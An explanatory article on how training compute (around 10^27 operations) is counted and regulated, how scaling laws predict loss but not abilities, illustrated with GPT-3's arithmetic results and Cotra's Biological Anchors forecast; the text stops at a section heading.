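# Predicting what a model trained with 10^27 operations can do, and why the answer depends on the training algorithms

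## What 10^27 operations means, and the steps from compute to abilities

Training compute is the total arithmetic that chips perform to produce an AI model. Researchers count it in operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and usually abbreviate the unit as FLOP, for "floating-point operation". Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a large public database of such figures, estimates that the training compute of the leading language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One training run in 2026 used an estimated total close to 10^27 operations, which is a thousand trillion trillion.

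Developers want to know what a training run of 10^27 operations will produce before they pay for it, and governments want to know before anyone releases the result. The number of operations is not enough to predict this, because a model's abilities also depend on what its developers train it to do. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) records that in 2017 two DeepMind programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, became the first AI models trained with more than 10^23 operations. They played Go superbly, but that was all they could do. OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which came two years later, took fewer operations to train and could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject, though it could not play Go.

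In the broad sense, the training algorithm includes every choice about how to use the operations: the model's architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model), the split between model size and data, the choice of data, and the type of training. The hard part of any forecast about 10^27 operations is estimating how much these choices change the result at equal compute.

### Counting operations

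A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training program then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for each token, so a prediction costs 2 operations per parameter. Working out which way to nudge the parameters costs about twice as much again, another 4. The total gives a rule that the whole field uses:

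C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, with repeated text counted each time. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, contains the derivation. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.8 × 10^25.

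For a run of 10^27 operations, N times D must be about 1.7 × 10^26. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 170 trillion tokens would fit, as would one with 3 trillion parameters trained on 56 trillion tokens, but the two would differ in quality. The split between parameters and tokens that gives the best predictions for a fixed number of operations is called compute-optimal.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, illustrates this with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Each token therefore takes about as much compute as it would in an ordinary model one eighteenth the size.

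When nobody outside the company knows N and D, there is a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the running time. Take 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, roughly the 16-bit rating of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI puts typical utilization at 30 to 50 percent of peak. At 40 percent:

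100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^20 operations a second

10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

At 30 percent utilization the same run takes 154 days, and at 50 percent it takes 93.

That cluster size is realistic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*. Earlier, when the standard chip was the slower H100, Josh You of Epoch AI said in the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a 10^27 run would need at least 200,000 chips. Lee (2025), in an Epoch AI note on the largest data center at the time, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a 10^27 run would occupy that whole site for about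 two months.

### Why two counts of 10^27 may not match

One reason is rounding. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser but the arithmetic faster, and 8-bit operations run about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends counting every operation the same at any precision, on the ground that capabilities depend mainly on the total number of operations. Epoch AI applies no weighting either. So the cluster in the example could switch to 8-bit arithmetic and reach "10^27" in about 58 days, with no new chips. Whether the model would be equally good depends on how well the developer's algorithms control the rounding errors.

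A bigger reason is that training has several stages and people disagree about which to count. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large text collection, producing what is called a base model. A base model continues the text it is given, so it will extend a half-finished news story but may follow a question with more questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For example, a model might write a hundred versions of a short computer program. An automatic test then picks out those that run correctly, and the training program makes the model more likely to write programs like them.

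According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of total compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, so it hardly mattered how anyone counted the rest. It matters now because developers also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, synthetic data (training text that another model wrote) and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Much of this compute often goes uncounted.

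In a hypothetical case, a company pretrains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and adds 1 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning. The model also learns from a private teacher model that took 8 × 10^26 operations to train. Careful people could honestly report the total as 3 × 10^26 if they count only pretraining, 4 × 10^26 if they add reinforcement learning, or 12 × 10^26 if they also include the teacher.

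Official rules do not remove the problem, because they differ. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) tell developers of the largest models that they should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. For a distilled model, the operations used to train the original count too, according to a summary of the guidelines by the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). Under the guidelines, developers may leave out testing and experiments from which only humans learned. The Frontier Model Forum would also leave out discarded versions of the model and calculations that chips repeat to save memory.

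These totals are all far below the full amount needed to develop a model. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out that the final run is the last step of a long search, which includes experiments at many sizes and whole models that the company never releases.

### A ladder of known runs

Training OpenAI's first GPT model took 18 quintillion operations (1.8 × 10^19) in 2018, and training GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10^27) in 2026. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) relays both figures from a New York Times count based on Epoch AI's estimates. Most of the steps in between are also estimates.

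| Model | Developer, year | Operations | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI, 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | New York Times, from Epoch AI estimates, via Parekh |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | above 10^23 | Rahman and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from chips and running time; low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from parameters and tokens; high precision |
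| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI; low precision |
| Grok-3 | xAI, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI; high precision |
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, 2026 | nearly 10^27 | New York Times, from Epoch AI estimates, via Parekh |

Even Epoch AI's most confident estimates of training compute may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its least confident ones by a factor of about thirty. The order of models with similar estimates is therefore less certain than the overall increase in compute.

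When a developer has disclosed too little to estimate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI sometimes works backwards from test results. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then reads off how much compute a model with the observed score would probably have needed. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose true figures it knew, the typical error was a factor of 2.2. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. These estimates may be accurate enough for a ladder of models ranked by compute. But using them as evidence that compute predicts test scores would be circular, because they are derived from test scores, and Epoch AI warns users to exclude them from such analyses.

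### Why lawmakers count operations

Compute is an appealing proxy for ability in large part because a developer can calculate the operations in a planned run before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model before it exists. Several laws now rely on this proxy.

Under the EU's AI Act, the threshold for a "general-purpose" model is generally 10^23 operations, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Above 10^25, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties such as tracking and reporting serious incidents, though the developer can contest the presumption. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 and expressly includes fine-tuning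 (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning in the count, according to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025). A run of 10^27 is therefore 100 times the European threshold for systemic risk and 10 times the Californian threshold.

Proposals for international agreements to limit AI training use the same measure. Today's thresholds rely on developers' own reports, but rival nations would want some way to check them. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* addresses this problem.

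The proxy can cover too many models or miss capable ones. As chips get cheaper, more models exceed a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A developer with better methods can also build a capable model below the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists several ways to do this, including distilling an existing model and using more compute after training, when the model is answering questions. California's legislature seems to have expected such problems, since SB 53 orders a state department to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition.

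### From operations to loss

Forecasting what people can do with a model trained with 10^27 operations requires three steps: predicting the model's loss from the number of operations, its benchmark scores from its loss, and its practical uses from its benchmark scores.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a large body of text that it did not train on, and lower is better.

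A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data or compute. A common form is

L = E + k × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the compute, and k and b are constants that researchers fit to small runs. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, since text is never fully predictable. With invented numbers, suppose the floor is 1.50 and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part above the floor by a fifth. A run of 10^24 operations with a loss of 2.00 then implies 1.90 at 10^25, 1.82 at 10^26 and 1.76 at 10^27. A developer can fit the curve cheaply and read off the expensive point.

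The curve holds for only one training algorithm, however. Suppose a new algorithm reaches the loss of 1.90 with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, where the old one needed 10^25. The new algorithm has a compute multiplier of 4. Effective compute is the actual number of operations times this multiplier, so a run of 10^27 operations with the new algorithm has an effective compute of 4 × 10^27 relative to the old one, and its loss would be about 1.72. A figure for effective compute means little unless the reader knows which older algorithm is the baseline. A multiplier measured on small runs may also shrink or grow on large ones.

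### From loss to benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Loss is an average over every token, including the easy ones, while a benchmark score often depends on getting a few hard tokens right in a row. For example, if a sum has a ten-digit answer, a model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.5 gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 0.9 per digit, it succeeds 35 percent of the time. As the probability per digit rises, the loss on those digits falls smoothly, but most of the rise in the score happens over a fairly narrow range.

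Epoch AI regards scores as predictable from compute within one family of models, where the developer changes the size but keeps the data and training methods the same. Across families that differ in data and training, scores still correlate with compute, but compute predicts them less accurately. Reinforcement learning weakens the relationship further, because it can raise scores on mathematics or programming without improving next-token prediction on ordinary text. Epoch AI therefore did not try to infer the training compute of "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 from their scores.

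A single benchmark is also a poor way to compare models from different years, because old models score near zero on hard benchmarks and new models score near 100 percent on easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score that puts these models on a common scale. In one edition, GPT-6 Astra had 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* broke the index down by subject and found the order of the top two reversed for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167 and Astra had 164. Two models with almost the same index can be good at different things, and we can't tell which things from the number of operations used to train them.

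### From benchmark scores to what people can do with the model

Benchmark tasks tend to be short and self-contained, with answers that are easy to check. Real work is longer and vaguer, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. The time horizon is one attempt at a measure closer to real work. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

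A model's usefulness also depends on its harness, the software around it that supplies tools and files and lets it check its work and try again. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. A better harness can therefore make a finished model more useful without any more training compute.

Algorithms therefore affect all three steps, and the last step has the fewest measurements. A direct way to measure it is to give models real work instead of benchmark questions. Epoch AI did this in November 2026, when it tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work.

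## GPT-3: the loss was forecast, the abilities were not

By January 2020, researchers at OpenAI had a working method for the first step, predicting loss from operations. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and found that simple formulas fitted the losses. In May OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and its loss was very close to the predicted curve. But GPT-3 could also add three-digit numbers and learn a new task from a few examples, and nobody could have predicted either ability from the curve.

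### The formula for loss

For a model limited only by its compute budget, the formula is

L = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.05

where C is the number of operations and L the loss per token. It assumes plenty of text and the best choice of model size for the budget. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

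The constants apply to Transformers, the architecture behind GPT-3 and nearly all its successors, and to one way of splitting text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that a Transformer's shape hardly affected its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But because the exponent is small, lowering the loss by 3 percent takes about 1.8 times the compute. A difference between two algorithms that looks negligible on a loss chart can therefore match the effect of almost doubling the compute. The older LSTM architecture, which reads text one token at a time, did as well as Transformers near the start of a passage but fell behind on later tokens.

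The formula predicts that loss keeps falling toward zero as compute grows, so it could not hold forever. Kaplan and colleagues also found a contradiction in their results. They recommended using most of a tenfold increase in compute to train a larger model, while less than doubling the amount of text. Eventually the formula would predict a lower loss than a model could reach with so little text. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to break down there or earlier. DeepMind's Chinchilla model showed in 2022 that the recommended split was itself a mistake. For 10^27 operations the formula gives a loss of about 1.18, but that is about a thousand times more compute than their estimated breakdown point.

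### How close GPT-3 came

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3 and seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters. OpenAI trained each of the eight on 300 billion tokens, with nearly the same architecture as GPT-2. The models allow an unusually clean test of the effect of compute, because the algorithm stayed almost fixed while compute grew 1,400-fold from the smallest model to GPT-3.

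GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10^23 operations by the 6ND rule. The January formula gives a loss of 1.76 for that budget, and the slightly different curve in the GPT-3 paper gives 1.73. Brown and colleagues reported that the trend had continued for two more orders of magnitude with "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law. The forecast had held far outside the range of the original data, though GPT-3 had not yet passed the point where the trend was suspected to break down.

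Kaplan and colleagues had warned against inferring too much from such a success. They wrote that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared the loss curve to economic growth, which is smooth in total but doesn't show which technologies produce it.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of labelled examples to make it do a particular task. OpenAI instead put a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. To get a translation, a user could write several English sentences with their French versions, then one more English sentence, and let the model continue. This is called few-shot prompting. The model's parameters don't change, so whatever it picks up from the examples is gone when the next prompt begins.

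Larger models gained more from the examples. In one test, the model had to guess the last word of a passage. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76 to 86 percent but lowered the smallest model's from 43 to 22. In another test, the model had to recover a word after random punctuation and spaces were inserted between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". With only an instruction, GPT-3 succeeded 8 percent of the time. One example raised this to 45 percent, and a hundred to 67. The model with 13 billion parameters reached only 27 percent with a hundred examples.

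However, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that its open model, with 20 billion parameters, gained far more from five examples than GPT-3 models of similar size. Something in its training recipe evidently mattered as well as size, so even a good curve of few-shot gains against size would have described models trained with OpenAI's recipe.

### Arithmetic

The arithmetic results are the best-known surprise. OpenAI wrote 2,000 random problems of each type in ordinary English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers as correct. The table shows the percentage correct with few-shot prompting, from the full results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. For comparison, the last column shows scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

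| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition | 2-digit multiplication | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 16.3 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 26.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 51.6 |
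| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 | 71.2 |

Scores on quiz questions rose steadily with model size. Accuracy on three-digit addition stayed below 1 percent in the six smallest models, then reached 8 percent in the seventh and 80 percent in GPT-3. Some of this abruptness comes from the choice of model sizes, because OpenAI tested nothing between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and accuracy may have risen gradually across that gap. That doesn't explain the jump in two-digit addition, which went from 12 to 56 percent when the model only doubled in size.

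GPT-3 seems to have learned part of a method for arithmetic, which worked better on familiar numbers. To check whether it had memorized the answers, OpenAI searched its training text for the three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes that people make when working out a sum, such as forgetting to carry a 1. But the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models' arithmetic accuracy is highly correlated with how often the numbers in a problem appear in text collections. A model that had fully learned the method of addition would do equally well on common and rare numbers.

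GPT-3's fixed vocabulary also made arithmetic harder because it cut long numbers into chunks of irregular length, so the digits of two numbers often failed to line up. Gwern pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written soon after GPT-3 appeared, that adding commas to the numbers markedly improved five-digit addition. The table therefore understates what the finished model could do, and a different tokenizer might have produced different results with the same compute.

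### Gwern: lower loss requires understanding

The essay's main argument is about why predicting text should produce general ability. Early in training, a model makes large, easy gains as it learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words tend to appear together. Later gains are tiny and hard to get. Gwern roughly estimates that a model choosing at random between "he" and "she" after the name Janelle would improve its average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character if it always chose correctly. Avoiding contradictions, such as a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, would improve the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. But to avoid them, the model has to keep track of the story.

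Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can lower its loss further only by getting better at facts, causes, logic and people's motives. People predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern argued that if a model matched them on every text, it would be hard to deny that the model understood the text.

The essay explains arithmetic in the same way. A small network can lower its loss fastest by memorizing common sums. But it can't store every sum on the internet, and with enough data, a general procedure for addition takes less room than a list of sums. The procedure may then replace the list, in what Gwern calls a "phase transition". Almost none of the test problems appeared in the training text, which fits this explanation. GPT-3 did better on familiar numbers, which suggests that the replacement was incomplete.

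The argument includes no date or budget. Gwern acknowledged this when he asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively where these abilities would appear, and answered "Not that I know of." Gwern also wrote that by December 2020, almost no researcher had been willing to say which abilities a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have.

Gwern estimated from the curve that a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would have a loss of 1.24. Predicting text as well as a person would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which is 7 × 10^29 operations, or 700 times a 10^27 run. Gwern called this extrapolation irresponsible, and it depends on a guess that GPT-3's loss was twice a person's.

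GPT-3's loss was about 25 percent lower than GPT-2's. Gwern wrote that it was roughly half, but he compared a figure for GPT-2 in bits, or base-2 logarithms (3.3), with a figure for GPT-3 in natural logarithms (1.73). In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, which is also what Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size gives for 1.5 billion parameters. The next thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about 28 percent, so on this measure the step would be about the same size, not smaller as Gwern described. If anything, this strengthens Gwern's case for expecting more surprises, but it doesn't help predict what they would be.

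### nostalgebraist: bigger models, the same abilities

The blogger nostalgebraist accepted most of this reasoning in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost 2021). The post agreed that loss would keep falling with compute, that it might fall all the way to the true randomness of text, and that a model that got there would have a large share of human abilities. The disagreement was about how much compute a noticeable gain in intelligence would take. The loss curves matter a great deal if it takes ten times more, but they are irrelevant if it takes 10^100 times more. The enthusiasts' only evidence on this point was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, which nostalgebraist thought was poor evidence.

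One reason was that a few-shot test measures both whether the model can do the task and whether it can work out from the prompt which task the user means. Larger models improve at both, and readers tend to credit the whole improvement to the first. A better test would train the model directly on the task, so that it doesn't have to guess what the task is. BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the paper's tasks with this training as GPT-3 did with prompting. nostalgebraist concluded that scale mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and easier to use. Larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and not smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. Their abstract reasoning would stay relatively weak, and little would come of it.

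The arithmetic results are a fairly good test of the point about prompts. GPT-3 got 34 percent of three-digit additions right with no examples and 80 percent with fifty. The parameters were identical, so the examples were bringing out an ability that the bare question did not, as nostalgebraist would expect. But "What is 48 plus 76?" is hardly ambiguous, and the smaller models were given the same fifty examples, yet the 6.7-billion-parameter model got fewer than 1 percent of three-digit additions right. It probably failed because it could not add such numbers reliably, not because the prompt left the task unclear. A fair version of nostalgebraist's test would have fine-tuned all eight models on addition, but OpenAI left fine-tuning GPT-3 to later work.

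The essay correctly predicted that later systems would be highly impactful, but it was wrong about reasoning. The leading models of 2026 solve research problems in mathematics and finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Gwern's general expectation has held up much better, including the guess that developers would combine a large pretrained model with reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding.

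This does not settle whether pretraining alone would have been enough. Developers also added reinforcement learning, better data and time to reason before answering, whereas nostalgebraist was writing about the effects of making a GPT larger. Gwern's emphasis on size also looks less justified now. Gwern anticipated models with trillions of parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 is far more capable than GPT-3 and uses about a fifth as many parameters for each token. nostalgebraist's essay was published in November 2021 as an unfinished draft, with a note that its author no longer fully endorsed some of its claims.

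### Yudkowsky and Christiano: could anyone have predicted it?

In 2021 GPT-3 became a test case in a wider argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI alignment at OpenAI. They disagreed about whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky's side complained that nobody had said in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so a smooth, predictable loss gave little warning of anything people cared about. Christiano's side replied that smooth measures of performance could be forecast, and that few people had tried to make specific forecasts. If hardly anyone tried to predict GPT-3's abilities, the failure to predict them is weak evidence that they were unpredictable.

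We can make the attempt now, using only what OpenAI could have known before it trained GPT-3. The table below shows the results of fitting a straight line to the few-shot scores of the seven smaller models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* against the logarithm of model size, then extending it to 175 billion parameters.

| Test | Forecast from the smaller models (%) | GPT-3's score (%) |
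|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, an average over several language-understanding tests | 76 | 73 |
| TriviaQA, quiz questions | 88 | 71 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the best ending | 95 | 79 |
| Removing inserted symbols from a word | 32 | 67 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 10 | 29 |
| 3-digit addition | 8 | 80 |

The first row supports Christiano's side, since a straight-line forecast would have missed the SuperGLUE average by only three points. The line overshoots the quiz and story-ending scores by about 16 points because progress slowed between the last two models, even though those scores look just as smooth. For addition, the straight-line forecast is useless. A curve kept between 0 and 100 percent is not much better, giving 16 percent for three-digit addition.

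A forecaster might still have noticed that two-digit addition improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, while three-digit addition had just begun to improve. They could reasonably have predicted that three-digit addition would come next, though predicting 80 percent accuracy would have taken luck. That supports Christiano's point about how few people tried. But the pattern appeared late, and a forecaster with only the first six models would have seen almost no sign of it. Some of the difficulty comes from scoring whole answers as right or wrong, which became the centre of a later dispute about "emergent" abilities.

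Gwern suggested a way to reconcile the two sides, which is that a smooth loss curve may be the average of many separate jumps, each too small to see. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum, and that a model suddenly goes from giving the correct digit a probability of 0.1 to giving it 0.95. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.05, but the average loss over all text falls by only about 0.00002. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing only the random starting point of a training run moved the loss by about 0.02, a thousand times as much, so nobody watching the loss would notice that the model had learned to add.

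That makes the suggestion possible, but it does not show that most abilities arrive in jumps. Of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, only arithmetic and the removal of inserted symbols clearly improve in jumps, and many others improve steadily with size. People also became steadily worse at telling the models' news articles from real ones as the models grew. Their accuracy was 76 percent for the smallest model, between 60 and 68 percent for the next five, 55 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model and 52 percent for GPT-3, barely better than guessing. A proper test of Gwern's idea would track the loss on particular kinds of token, such as the digits in sums, across many closely spaced model sizes.

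Given the invisible jump, Yudkowsky's complaint still holds in a narrower form. Anyone who wants to know whether a larger model will be able to add has to measure addition on smaller ones, and so has to think of testing it beforehand. OpenAI's researchers chose the arithmetic tests themselves, and they would have had no such table for an ability they hadn't thought to test.

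## Biological Anchors: a forecast built on 2020 algorithms

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy shared *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a forecast that connected training operations to effects on the world economy. She estimated how many operations it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, and when a developer could afford them. Transformative here means able to raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), gave the results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

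That median now looks about twenty years too late. Because Cotra wrote down her inputs, we can work out which one caused the error.

### Estimating the operations

The calculation starts with the human brain, which Cotra took to perform the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, to allow for the crudeness of 2020 designs. In existing neural networks the number of parameters rises in step with the operations, which suggested a model with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute is then

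C = F × H × R

where F is the number of operations per second of experience, H the length in seconds of one round of practice, and R the number of rounds. Larger models need more rounds, and Cotra assumed that R grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters.

She called H the "effective horizon length". It is roughly how much experience a model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. Feedback comes within a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that is learning to run a company. H is a property of the training, unlike the time horizon, which describes a finished model. H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, so she treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses. With a medium horizon of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, and 10^14 rounds, the total is 10^16 × 32,000 × 10^14, or about 3 × 10^34 operations.

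The lifetime anchor starts with the 10^24 operations a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this total by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. The genome anchor assumes a model that takes as much computation to run as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the operations performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. If 10^21 worm-sized animals were alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, each performing 10^4 operations a second, the total is 10^41 operations.

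| Anchor | Median operations, 2020 algorithms | Weight | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years |

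The remaining 10 percent went to the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough.

The three brain-sized networks in the table share the same estimate of the brain and the same model size. They differ only in how long the model runs before it gets feedback, which is a choice about the type of training. That difference alone changes the median by a factor of ten million. So even on Cotra's own figures, the forecast depends much more on the training algorithm than on the biology.

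David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, his main criticism was of the draft's "ecumenical" approach to combining the anchors. If the anchors were independent estimates of one quantity, a standard Bayesian calculation would give more weight to the more precise ones and produce a narrower range. Cotra instead treated them as rival hypotheses and kept the whole range.

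### The chance that 10^27 would be enough

The lifetime anchor originally had a median of about 10^27 operations. Cotra raised it, reasoning that if so little compute could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already. She ruled out everything below 10^23 operations, about what DeepMind used for its StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and discounted values between 10^23 and 10^27 on a sliding scale.

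These figures suggest that she gave a probability of roughly 4 or 5 percent to 10^27 operations or fewer. The discount removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability, all of it from the half below 10^27. That leaves 20 parts in 70, or 29 percent, below 10^27, and with a weight of 5 percent the anchor contributes 1.4 percentage points. If the short-horizon distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, it contributes about 2 points, and the medium-horizon one contributes nearly 1.

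That probability assumes 2020 algorithms. At the halving times in the table, 10^27 operations with 2026 algorithms would be equivalent to between three and eight times as many with 2020 algorithms, which would raise the probability to 6 or 7 percent.

### From operations to dates

To get dates, Cotra compared the number of operations needed to train transformative AI with the number a developer could buy. The first falls as algorithms improve. The second rises as chip prices fall and as developers become willing to spend more on a single run. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the chance that the number a developer could buy has reached the number needed by then.

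In 2020, a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so a run of 10^27 would have cost $10 billion. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), which builds on Cotra's data, combined possible budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion with falling prices to estimate runs of 10^28 to 10^34 operations over the following decades. It assumed no significant improvement in algorithms. Within a year, its author added a note that the estimate already felt out of date because it did not account for Chinchilla.

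Cotra based her estimate of the speed of algorithmic improvement mainly on one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained a series of image classifiers. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, the breakthrough network of 2012, to reach the same accuracy, so the operations needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra thought this rate was probably too fast for her forecast, because researchers can aim directly at a score on an image test but can't measure progress towards a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She therefore lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any of the other three main parts.

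### Yudkowsky: an anchor fixes nothing

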